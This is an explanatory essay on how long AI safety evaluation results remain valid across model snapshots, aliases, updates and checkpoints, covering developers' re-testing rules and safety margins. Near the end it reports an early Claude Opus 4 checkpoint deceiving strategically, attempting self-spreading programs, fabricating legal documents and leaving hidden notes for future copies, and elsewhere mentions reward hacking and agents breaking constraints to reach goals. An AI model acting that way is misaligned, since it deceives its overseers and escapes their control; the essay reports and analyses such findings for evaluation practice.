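# How long an AI safety evaluation stays valid: model versions, updates and re-testing

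## What an evaluation result states, and what a model version is

An AI safety evaluation tests what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its protections resist misuse. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and outside bodies such as government institutes and non-profit evaluators run others. Regulators, customers and journalists then cite the results, often long afterwards. But each test is run on one version of a system at a particular time, and developers change their systems frequently, sometimes without changing the name. Anyone who relies on a result has to decide how far it still applies to the system in use, and specialists disagree about how to decide.

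In an invented example, an evaluator sends 500 harmful requests to a chat model called Larch in March. Larch refuses 490 of them, or 98 per cent, which is above the pass mark of 95 per cent. In September a hospital buys a patient-information service that runs on Larch, and someone writes in the purchasing file, "Larch has passed an independent safety test." The statement is true, but it leaves out nearly everything the hospital needs to judge whether the result applies to the service it is buying.

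### The result as a record

The March result, written out in full, is a record with six entries, and the September service may match few of them.

| Entry | March test | September service |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The version of 10 March, with its safety filter on, brief instructions from the evaluator and no web access | Whatever the name "Larch" now reaches, with the hospital's own instructions and web search |
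| Tasks | 500 requests in English for help with crimes and weapons | Patients' questions in several languages |
| Grader | A second AI model, with a person checking 100 of its verdicts | Nobody, unless a patient complains |
| Elicitation effort | Three wordings of each request | Thousands of users, a few of them persistent |
| Date | 14 to 18 March | September onwards |
| Score | 490 refusals out of 500 | Unknown |

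The grader is the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a refusal. Elicitation means the prompting, tools, extra training and computing power a tester uses to bring out what a model can do. If the tester made little effort, a low score on a dangerous task is weak evidence that the model could not do better.

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, treats the problem as partly one of grammar. A statement that a named model scored 68 per cent when queried in September 2024 is a dated observation, whereas "large language models score 68 per cent" is a present-tense claim about a changing population, and it can go out of date even if the experiment remains sound. Iacono recommends the form "snapshot X, run on date Y, achieved Z under configuration C". The hospital's six-month gap is not unusual compared with the 40 studies Iacono audited. The newest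 model in each study was a median 281 days old when the study appeared, and in 35 of the 40, at least one of the model families already had a public successor. Iacono picked the studies for variety, so the figures describe only those 40.

### From a training run to a chat product

Larch begins as a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training program adjusts until the model predicts text well. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Further training teaches the model to follow some instructions and refuse others. Evaluators may receive a checkpoint from any point in this process, not necessarily the one customers later use.

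Some tests should not use the released version of a model. To learn what a model could do for a determined criminal, testers want a version that refuses nothing. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, call this the pre-mitigation model. They add that it may never have existed during development, because developers can train for helpfulness and refusal together. In that case, the developer has to make a "helpful-only" version for the test, and the result applies to weights that no customer will use.

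On 10 March the developer releases a checkpoint under a unique identifier, larch-2-0310. This is a snapshot, a fixed released version, and a customer who requests it by that identifier should get the same weights in September as in March. The developer also offers an alias, larch-2, which is a shorter name that the developer can point at a different snapshot at any time.

Real naming schemes make the two easy to confuse. According to *Model IDs and versioning*, in Anthropic's Claude documentation, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 identifies a dated snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version. Anthropic dropped the dates from the 4.6 generation onwards, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but identifies one fixed snapshot. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes chat-latest as an alias for the newest "Instant" model in ChatGPT and says that OpenAI regularly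 updates the snapshot behind it. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists one such update on 24 June and another on 7 October. By the October update, OpenAI had also changed its description of the alias, to the latest model available to users on several ChatGPT plans. A result for chat-latest from May 2026 therefore predates at least two changes to the system behind that name.

Even a snapshot is only part of the system a patient uses. The model receives a system prompt, standing instructions from the company that runs the service, before it receives the patient's question. Filters may block the question or the answer. The model may have tools such as web search, a memory of earlier conversations, and a reasoning budget that limits how much computation it uses before it replies. The configuration is all of this together with the model's weights and the software that serves it. Ristea and Mavroudis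 (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, also include hardware and the routing of requests where they may materially affect the behaviour under test. They note that providers can serve different configurations to different regions or account types, or try a new one on a fraction of users, so two people who type the same model name on the same day may reach different systems.

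Anthropic promises customers that it will not update the "weights or configuration" behind an existing identifier. The same page says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and that these changes occasionally make minor differences to behaviour. Anthropic evidently means something narrower by "configuration" than Ristea and Mavroudis do. Such changes may hardly matter for a test of mathematical skill, but they could matter a good deal for a test of refusals, since a classifier may produce many of the refusals.

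### The steps from "it passed" to "it is safe"

The hospital's reasoning has four premises, none of which appears in the purchasing file:

1. The test measured what it claims to measure.
2. The score was good enough for the safety claim.
3. The system that the hospital's patients use now is the one the evaluator tested.
4. The present conditions of use resemble the conditions of the test.

If all four hold, the hospital has reason to conclude that the service is currently safe in the respect tested. Different events can make each one false.

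A result can become less credible even if the model has not changed. For example, the March test may have measured whether Larch recognises alarming words, and a politely worded request for the same help would have succeeded. That flaw existed from the start, but researchers may not find it until July. Publishing a test can also make it less reliable for later versions. If the 500 requests end up in the next version's training data, a rerun will partly measure how well the model remembers them.

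An evaluation result that met a safety threshold can stop meeting it if the threshold changes. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a law firm tolerates serious defects in at most 3 per cent of the memos that an AI application drafts and a lawyer reviews. If one memo in a sample of 200 is defective, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate is 2.35 per cent, which supports the firm's claim that the rate is within its tolerance. If two are defective, the bound is 3.11 per cent and the claim is unresolved. If the firm later tightened its tolerance to 2 per cent, the sample with one defective memo would no longer support the claim, even though nothing new had been observed.

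Whether patients are using the system that the evaluator tested depends on the system's name, or identifier, as well as its configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis split every claim that a system has some safety property into two assertions. The first is that some configuration had the property when an evaluator tested it, and the second is that the identifier still leads to that configuration. Let r(i; c) be the configuration that identifier i reaches on occasion c. The identifier is stable over a context C (a period, a region, a group of users) if r(i; c) is the same configuration on every occasion in C. Ristea and Mavroudis call the claim "bound" if the identifier is stable and leads to a configuration. An unbound claim may be true of some configuration, but nobody can tell from the identifier which one.

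They apply this to a certificate that a regulator issues at one date and others rely on later. With a stable identifier, a later reader can ask whether the system is still the certified one. Without one, the regulator must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every use as possibly involving an uncertified system. Proving which system is running under a given name is a separate technical problem, but often the records don't identify the exact version in the first place. Only seven of Iacono's 40 studies gave a dated snapshot or a comparably exact identifier. *Silent Updates* (2026), a scorecard for providers' disclosures, therefore includes the basic question of whether a model card, the document that describes a released model, specifies the exact version the developer evaluated.

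A test can stop resembling actual use even if the developer does nothing, for example when the hospital writes a new system prompt, switches on web search, or opens the service to patients who write in Polish. The test may not have resembled the hospital's use even on the first day, since the March evaluator never claimed to simulate a hospital.

Because these breaks are separate events, the value of a result need not decline smoothly. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) uses an exponential decay curve as a rough model of how evidence ages, but notes that the decay is often discontinuous and does not always go in one direction. For example, moving an alias can immediately break the link between a result and a service, and if the developer then restores the old configuration, the old result applies again.

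### "It cannot" and "it does not"

Safety evaluations test three different things, and their results go out of date for different reasons. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can correct a faulty laboratory procedure. A propensity evaluation tests what the model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it lies to a user to reach a goal. A safeguard evaluation tests whether refusals, filters and other protections hold when someone tries to get around them. The Larch test mixed the last two. It recorded how the model and its filter responded to harmful requests, but it also tried three wordings of each request, which is a mild attack on the safeguards.

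For some years, the main argument for releasing a model was that it was too limited to be dangerous. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article written when OpenAI's o1 model was new, explained the reasoning that a model that fails a biology quiz can hardly help anyone build a biological weapon. The article also showed how quickly such an argument could stop being valid. Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. By September, o1-preview scored 75 per cent on its questions about errors in laboratory instructions, against roughly 79 per cent for human experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted at the time that arguments based on what models cannot do would fail within a year.

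Once a tester shows that a snapshot can do something dangerous, the finding stays true of that snapshot. But if one tester fails to show it, the next may succeed with better prompts or tools, which is why Bowen and colleagues say that evaluations give only a lower bound on risk. New models are also usually more capable, since developers build them to be, so it is at least somewhat foreseeable that a claim that a model cannot do something will stop holding for its successors.

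Safety results can improve or worsen from one model version to the next. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, which test whether an AI agent breaks constraints in pursuit of a result. The violation rate fell in five of the newer models and rose in four. The largest rises were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT. Both have 95 per cent confidence intervals that exclude zero, and the paper bases its claim about change between generations on these two. With only 40 scenarios, the smaller changes may be noise, but a buyer who assumed that the newer model would behave at least as well would have been wrong about Grok and GPT.

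Iacono proposes a guide to which claims go out of date fastest. Claims about capability age when a major successor arrives or the test set-up changes materially, while claims about refusals and other behaviour age when the product, the access route or the provider's policy changes. Under this scheme, a new system prompt, though a smaller change than a new model, may cast doubt on a claim that a model does not do something, while having little effect on a claim that it cannot. Iacono offers the scheme as a reporting aid and has not validated it.

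Claims about safeguards have a further weakness. Bowen and colleagues observe that methods for tricking models past their protections keep evolving, so a test of safeguards covers only the attacks that the testers thought to try. They recommend reporting results from before and after the developer adds protections, which shows whether a model's safety depends on its lack of dangerous abilities or on its safeguards. A model that readily agrees to dangerous requests may be safe to release, but only because it lacks the abilities to carry them out. Bowen and colleagues warn that the developer will need stronger protections before releasing a more capable successor. A model that has the abilities but reliably refuses may be safe behind a controlled interface, as long as the refusals hold and nobody steals the weights.

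### Goodman's riddle and the joins between studies

Using a past test means drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that the observations alone cannot determine which conclusions to draw. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is first examined before some future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence supports the prediction that emeralds first examined after t will be green and the prediction that they will be blue.

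Goodman argued that "grue" seems contrived, with a date hidden in its definition, only because we start with the words "green" and "blue". A speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (green and blue swapped) would need a date to define "green". He concluded that people are right to base predictions on well-entrenched words, meaning those they have used successfully in many past predictions.

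Reynolds applies the riddle to AI tests, saying that many ordinary descriptions fit the same scores, even though evaluators do not invent predicates with dates in them. Larch's results fit "refuses harmful requests", "refuses harmful requests in English" and "refuses requests that contain alarming words" equally well. Another 5,000 requests from the same template might not distinguish between these descriptions, but they predict different behavior as soon as a patient writes in another language.

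For model updates, even the date seems less far-fetched than Reynolds allows. "Refuses harmful requests until the developer moves the alias in August, and fewer of them afterwards" has the same form as "grue", and a developer could make it true in an afternoon. Entrenchment helps less here than with emeralds, because nobody has a comparably long record of successfully predicting one snapshot's refusal rate from the last. Rather than rest the case on entrenchment, Reynolds looks for support in direct samples from the new setting, deliberate variation of whatever might change the result, background knowledge, and repetition on new systems, sites or periods.

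Reynolds's main contribution concerns what happens when several such steps follow one another. Let C₁ and C₂ be two inferences, each with enough evidence behind it for its purpose. Then:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Good grounds for each step are not enough to justify taking one after the other. Reynolds describes the start and end of each step by five fields: the object under test, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. All five must match between the end of one step and the start of the next, or someone must supply separate evidence to bridge the difference.

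Suppose that in August Larch's developer reports that its new snapshot scores within one point of the old one on a set of coding and general-knowledge tasks. The March test and the August comparison are both sound, but they don't show that the new snapshot refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests, because the August comparison measured correct answers rather than refusals. Reynolds calls this "spurious adjacency" and gives an example from legal research, in which a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly from texts that the tester supplies, and lawyers catch 99 per cent of the invented citations in an application's drafts. Both percentages can be true while a fifth of the final memos are defective, if the application also omits a controlling case on one request in five and the lawyers don't check for omissions.

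A chain can also break when all five fields match. Let B be a system's benchmark result, D the state of its draft answer, and Z the final outcome after some check on the draft. Then:

P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) · P(D = d | B)

One study may measure how draft quality varies with the benchmark result, and another may measure how often the check catches bad drafts in general. The formula needs the catch rate for systems with a given benchmark result. The general rate can be used instead if the check is equally likely to catch a bad draft whatever the system's benchmark result.

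Suppose that in 2,000 requests, the old version of a model called Larch writes 40 harmful drafts and the new version writes 10. A filter stops 45 of these 50 drafts, a catch rate of 90 per cent. Applying that rate to the new version's 10 drafts suggests that one will get through. But suppose the old version's harmful drafts are crude and the filter stops all 40, while the new version's are subtle and it stops only five. Then five get through from the new version and none from the old. The new version is more dangerous in service even though it writes fewer harmful drafts, and both the draft counts and the catch rate are correct.

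Carry-forward is the use of a result from one version or date as evidence about a later one. It nearly always involves joins of this sort, and there are three main views of when it is justified. The first is that a result holds until the model changes enough to matter, so a developer may keep relying on it while measured capability stays well below the level that calls for stronger safeguards. The second, stricter view is that a result applies only to the version tested and that any other version needs new evidence, though Reynolds, whose argument supports this caution, would reopen only the links that an update affects. The third is that a safety claim expires at a set time or after a stated event unless someone renews it.

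## The view that a result holds until the model changes enough

Rerunning every safety test each time Larch's developer changes the model would be slow and expensive. Testers who look for dangerous abilities have to prepare a version of the model that doesn't refuse, give it tools, and work out whether it failed a task because it lacked the skill or because the test was flawed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed about a month for a full round of such work.

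Frequent testing can also make the tests worse. Anthropic once scheduled full evaluations every three months. It later said this had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over more comprehensive ones and better methods, according to a statement reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online commentary on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

Many updates are small. If Larch fails most steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure in March, and the developer then trains it to format its answers more neatly, it will almost certainly fail those steps in April too. The March result can remain useful as long as the change was too small to make the model dangerous. On this view, a developer needs to know how large each change is and how large the safety margin is, meaning the distance between the model's measured capability and the level that calls for stronger safeguards.

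### Anthropic's rule: four times the compute or six months

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in May 2025 and has since been replaced, turned this reasoning into a procedure. It listed capability thresholds and the safeguards a model would need at each one. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which meant stronger protection against misuse and theft of its weights. Higher thresholds required ASL-4.

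The procedure began with a preliminary check that compared a model with the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic counted the model as "notably more capable" if it showed a gain of at least 4x in "effective compute" on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of bringing out capability had accumulated. If a model met neither condition, no further testing was necessary, although a designated executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, could still order it.

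Effective compute expresses an improvement in performance as the extra computing power that would have produced it. Let f(C) be the performance that the baseline model's training method would reach with an amount of computing power C. If the baseline model used C₀ and the new model performs at level s, the gain in effective compute is:

K = f⁻¹(s) / C₀

Suppose Larch's developer trains a new version with 1.5 times the computing power and a better algorithm, and it performs as well as the old method would have with three times the computing power. Then K is 3, and the developer can rely on the old assessment. If the next version improves by another factor of 1.5, K reaches 4.5 and a full assessment is due. Because each version is compared with the last fully assessed model, a developer can't put off a full assessment indefinitely by making its updates small.

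Anthropic planned to track effective compute using a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science. It would do this during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Anthropic described the method as an open research question and said it might replace the metric. A measure taken during pretraining doesn't include what the developer or its users add afterwards, and the six-month condition was meant to cover those additions.

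For models that needed a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that they were unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Its testers had to map the likely routes to serious harm, produce strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and try to bring those skills out with the resources a realistic attacker would have. They also had to informally forecast how much the results would improve before the next round of testing. The required safety margin allowed for the possibility that a customer might fine-tune the model, or someone might steal it, in the months after the test. Anthropic admitted that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

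Two provisions made the rule more cautious. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. If a model was only just below the threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual 4x until the ASL-3 measures were in place.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* recounts that in Version 1, from September 2023, Anthropic promised an evaluation after every 4x jump in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and another every three months to monitor improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The second version kept the factor of four but doubled the interval to six months, and said only that Anthropic would run the preliminary check "routinely". If that meant every two months, the commentary points out, Anthropic could check after five and a half months, find nothing due, and not check again until seven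 and a half. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy read it as requiring a full assessment at least every six months, and the critic accepted that this was surely the intention.

Anthropic's rough estimates indicate how much growth the longer interval could allow without re-testing. In a footnote reproduced in the commentary, Anthropic put the average yearly growth of frontier training at 4.2x from computing power, 2.8x from better algorithms and, informally, 3x from improvements after pretraining, or about 35x in total. At those rates, the first two factors produce a 4x gain in a little under seven months, so both conditions would be met at around the same time. A model just short of both would have gained almost 4x from pretraining and 1.7x (the square root of 3) from later improvements, or about 7x in total. With the old three-month interval, the total would have been about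 5x. The commentary describes 3x a year as probably too high, in which case the longer interval would allow less growth than this.

### How large the margin has to be

Whether six months is short enough depends on how far the model is from the threshold. A result can last until the next test if:

measured level + measurement error + elicitation gains + growth before the next test < threshold

Measurement error arises because a finite set of tasks gives only an estimate. Elicitation gains are what better prompts, tools or fine-tuning could add to the same model. Growth is what the developer's own updates could add before the next test.

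One convenient scale, for example, is task length, which measures the jobs a model can complete on its own by how long they would take a skilled person. Anthropic used something similar as an early checkpoint. It considered a model to be below its thresholds for automated AI research as long as the model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours.

Suppose Larch's developer sets its threshold at eight hours, and Larch completes tasks of up to two hours. The true figure could be 1.3 times the measured one, and better elicitation could multiply it by another 1.5. Before any growth, the worst case is therefore 2 × 1.3 × 1.5 = 3.9 hours, less than half the threshold. The table shows how that figure changes at three assumed rates of growth.

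| Task length doubles every | Growth in six months | Worst case after six months | Time until the worst case reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8x | 7.1 hours | 7.3 months |
| 4 months | 2.8x | 11 hours | 4.1 months |
| 89 days | 4.1x | 16 hours | 3.0 months |

A six-month interval is short enough only at the slowest of these rates. At the fastest, the developer would need to re-test about every three months, the interval in Anthropic's first policy, even though Larch's measured level is only a quarter of the threshold.

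Doubling times of this kind compare the best models available at successive dates, so they describe the frontier rather than any one model. A snapshot with fixed weights does not improve by itself, though people may find better ways to use it. A minor update probably adds less than the frontier gains over the same period. The table is therefore a better guide to a developer's next major model than to Larch with tidier answers. A defender of the first view would say this is why small updates can go without a full test.

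### Alert thresholds and other developers' rules

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves a margin by setting an alert threshold slightly below each critical capability level, the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protection. The alert threshold is meant to warn that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind (2024) had already promised in the framework's first version to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level.

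Under version 3.1, published in April 2026, Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For each later version of the model, it first checks whether capabilities have changed materially, using factors such as the version's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks. It may also run light versions of the early warning evaluations. It does a new full assessment if the gain is material and could undermine the reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

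The framework has no equivalent of "4x or six months", so Google DeepMind can test more often, or move its alert thresholds, when progress is faster than expected. But it can also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. That could be a sensible correction of an alert that came too early or a way to avoid acting on it, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, considers the update an improvement overall but concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

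Other developers fall between these two approaches. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reproduces the rules that several of these developers had published by December 2025.

| Policy | Change to a model that calls for new tests | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 | 4x effective compute | 3 months |
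| Anthropic, version 2.2 | 4x effective compute | 6 months |
| Naver | Sixfold increase in performance | 3 months, as a goal |
| Microsoft | No set size | 6 months, for a lighter first check |
| Amazon | A major update that could meaningfully enhance capabilities | None fixed |
| OpenAI | An unexpectedly significant rise in capability, or a change in use that makes the old report inapplicable | None fixed |
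| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | A material rise in capability that could undermine the case for acceptable risk | None fixed |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, including how often the company commits to test. Anthropic, the only company to specify both a time interval and an amount of compute, scored 100 per cent on that criterion. Naver scored 90 per cent, and seven companies scored 10 per cent or less. METR's count is more favourable, with nine of the twelve policies addressing evaluation frequency, apparently because it includes statements that set no regular schedule.

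These grades cover companies' written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues caution that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A precise interval can still be too long. In the Larch example, a developer with Anthropic's six-month rule would score full marks, but at the two faster growth rates its model could pass the threshold before the next test.

### How developers have used the rule

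OpenAI relied on this kind of reasoning in 2024 for o1, its first full reasoning model. In the system card, which reports the model's safety tests, OpenAI said that it had made further post-training changes after its frontier testing and had judged that the earlier results applied to the improved model. This judgement covered one update, and OpenAI did not state how large such an update could be.

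Anthropic's policy set a limit on how much a model could change before it had to be tested again for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic applied this limit to Claude Opus 4.1, an update released about three months after Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the new model met neither condition for being notably more capable, so the policy didn't require new tests. Anthropic still ran automated tests of dangerous capabilities, along with shortened versions of its usual tests of behaviour.

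The behavioural results mostly support the idea that a small update has small effects. When Anthropic sent the two models requests that broke its usage policy, the older model responded harmlessly 97.27 per cent of the time and the newer one 98.76 per cent. In 1,160 simulated conversations that an AI auditor held with each model, the newer one cooperated with egregious misuse about 25 per cent less often. Both models very rarely refused innocent requests.

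Opus 4.1 did slightly worse than Opus 4 on some tests of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task through a loophole, and Anthropic thought that it might be somewhat more likely to do this in real use. It also seemed to show a few more signs of suspecting a test. Even small differences in a score can matter. The rise of 1.49 percentage points in harmless responses means that the rate of harmful ones fell by more than half, from 2.73 to 1.24 per cent. An equal fall in harmless responses would have raised that rate by more than half, to 4.22 per cent, and a check on effective compute would not have detected either change. Anthropic ran the policy-violation tests in English only, so a customer with Polish-speaking users would still have had to rely on results for Opus 4.

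In 2026, Anthropic compared new models with more capable ones that it had already assessed. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model didn't advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, and that catastrophic risks from releasing it remained low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk, meaning risk from a model that pursues aims its developer didn't intend. This argument is strong for dangerous abilities, because if the more capable model can't do something, the less capable one probably can't either. The Emirati company G42 also uses other organisations' results. According to METR, G42 presumes that its model is below a threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that is definitively below that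 threshold.

The argument is much weaker for behaviour, because a less capable model can easily be less honest or easier to trick. For behaviour, Anthropic also ran new tests on both models and reported that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties.

### Gains that nobody can measure yet

The margin condition includes elicitation gains, but Anthropic acknowledged in version 2.2 that it had no metric for them. It used calendar time instead, which assumes that elicitation improves by roughly the same amount in every six-month period. A single new technique could make that assumption false within weeks.

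*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* rejects Anthropic's claim that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, citing Anthropic's own statements. In its report on Claude 3, Anthropic said it expected that it had "substantially under-elicited" the model's capabilities. It later conceded that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts.

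The Anthropic employee who replied to the commentary conceded significant under-elicitation, but argued that the models were so far from the thresholds that even much better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. The critic had already agreed that this risk was low. This argument is good for a model that fails nearly everything, since the margin exists to absorb such errors. It becomes less convincing as models improve, because the developer measures the distance to the threshold with the same tests that understate what the model can do. If elicitation could raise Larch's task length by a factor of three instead of 1.5, its worst case would be 7.8 hours before any growth, leaving almost no margin.

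The measure of growth has a similar weakness, because a weighted average over coding and science data can rise slowly while one dangerous skill rises quickly. Anyone who infers from a small general gain that a weapons-related ability has barely changed is combining two studies that measure different outcomes, which Reynolds warns against. Anthropic's choice of tests in risk-relevant areas and Google DeepMind's light early warning evaluations reduce this problem, because both measure something closer to the skill in question. The officer's power to order a full assessment also helps, but only if someone has noticed a reason to use it.

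The newest models may have no margin left below the capability thresholds. Anthropic released both Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution. The blogger Zvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's safety assessment of that model, announced in September 2026, could not rule out that it had reached various thresholds. Defenders can answer that the rule already covers this, since a developer that can't show a model is far enough below a threshold must treat the model as having crossed it. But the model's safety then depends on refusals, filters and monitoring, and evidence about those is harder to carry forward to later versions.

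### Why the margin protects claims about behaviour less well

A margin works best for something that changes gradually and whose rate of change the developer can bound. Capability fits reasonably well, since better models usually need more computing power, better algorithms or better elicitation. Behaviour can change a great deal without any of these. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced responses that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI intended this improvement, but it shows how much one update can change behaviour even when its purpose is not to make the model more capable. Training for some other purpose could make the same behaviour worse.

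*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a related criticism of a recent case. Its author argues that some of Anthropic's reassuring conclusions rest on comparisons or evaluations that the card's own findings put in doubt, but doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. The card reports that the model had become less resistant to attacks while operating a computer, and the critic thinks Anthropic did too little about this. If so, a model that stayed within the known frontier of capability still became worse in a way that matters to anyone who lets it use their computer.

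Defenders can reply that Anthropic never meant the 4x rule to cover behaviour. Once a model needed ASL-3, version 2.2 separately required Anthropic to test the safeguards against persistent attackers, monitor them in use, fix newly discovered weaknesses quickly, and approve them again at least once a year. So the policy applied the margin to what a model could do, and Anthropic relied on continued observation to tell whether the safeguards still worked.

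A developer can also set a limit on how much behaviour may change. The system card *GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes OpenAI's deception tests primarily as a check for regressions. OpenAI would investigate further if it saw a more substantial deterioration in the most safety-relevant categories. This keeps the central idea of the first view, that small changes don't call for a full investigation, and it takes far less work than a month of expert testing. But OpenAI has to run the deception tests on the new version to find out whether the change in behaviour is small, whereas a developer with a large enough capability margin can sometimes skip the dangerous-capability tests.

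## The view that a result covers only the version tested

On the stricter view, a result for one build (a fixed combination of weights and other components) is at most a hypothesis about the next. Larch's developer can use the 98 per cent refusal rate from March to make a reasonable guess about the August version, but can confirm it only by testing that version.

### Why the size of a change is a poor guide

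Anyone who relies on the March result in August needs to know how far Larch's refusals could have moved in between. Let H(v) be the share of harmful requests that the old version v answers, and H(w) the share that the new version w answers. Let d be the size of the change between them, measured in training compute, for example, or in benchmark points. The most the new version could answer is:

H(w) ≤ H(v) + g(d)

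Here g(d) is the largest rise in harmful answers that a change of size d can cause. Larch answered 2 per cent of harmful requests in March and would still pass at 5 per cent, so the developer can rely on the old result only if g(d) is at most 3 percentage points.

Developers have a rough idea of g for capability, but nobody has established anything similar for behaviour. What the new training rewards probably matters more than the amount. A short round of training on conversations in which the model always complies could weaken refusals more than a long round on mathematics.

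Reynolds points out that versions in the same family may share training data and components without behaving alike, so a shared name doesn't extend a result to another version either. In his law-firm example, the firm tests one frozen build of its application on 400 requests and gets a clear answer for some uses. He enters "no estimate" for any later build and marks the claim as unresolved. He doesn't mark it as a failure, because the later build may be better. The hospital that bought Larch would likewise have to write "unknown" beside the August version until someone tested it.

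### Tests on unfinished models

The version in use can differ from the tested version as early as the day of release. Thorough evaluations take weeks, and a developer that waits for the final weights must either delay the release or shorten the tests. Testers therefore often receive a checkpoint while training continues, when the developer can still fix the problems they find. But each fix produces a model that those testers haven't examined, so early test results may apply less to the released model if they lead to many changes.

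In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds, from the same report, that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, and that some tests used checkpoints that OpenAI went on developing. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

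OpenAI may be right about those checkpoints, but two checkpoints with "nearly identical" weights and benchmark scores could still refuse harmful requests at different rates. OpenAI could support its claim by rerunning a sample of the safety tests on the final model and publishing both sets of scores. Zvi had already complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI's published data for o1 did not describe the model it released.

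OpenAI had promised specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, which require custom datasets and fine-tuning. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run these tests only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini says that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gives no such result for newer models. A stronger model might gain more from the same fine-tuning, and the GPT-4o result doesn't show how much more.

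#### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage, to examine an early checkpoint. According to Apollo's summary, which is reproduced in Anthropic's system card for the model, the checkpoint engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It sometimes tried to write self-spreading programs, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but still advised against deploying the model "either internally or externally".

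Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests. It attributed most of Apollo's findings, though not all, to the checkpoint deferring far too readily to harmful system prompts. Anthropic hadn't yet corrected this in the version Apollo received, and most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". After correcting it, Anthropic believed that the final model behaved roughly like other deployed models in such scenarios. Its evidence included similar scenarios in an automated audit, but it acknowledged that it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model.

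Apollo tested a version that Anthropic didn't release, and Anthropic ran different tests on the version it did. If Anthropic was right, the model's behaviour improved greatly between the early checkpoint and the final one, and Apollo's result no longer applied. If Anthropic was wrong, it released a model with a fault that Apollo considered serious enough to rule out deployment. Rerunning Apollo's tests on the final weights would have been the most direct way to find out.

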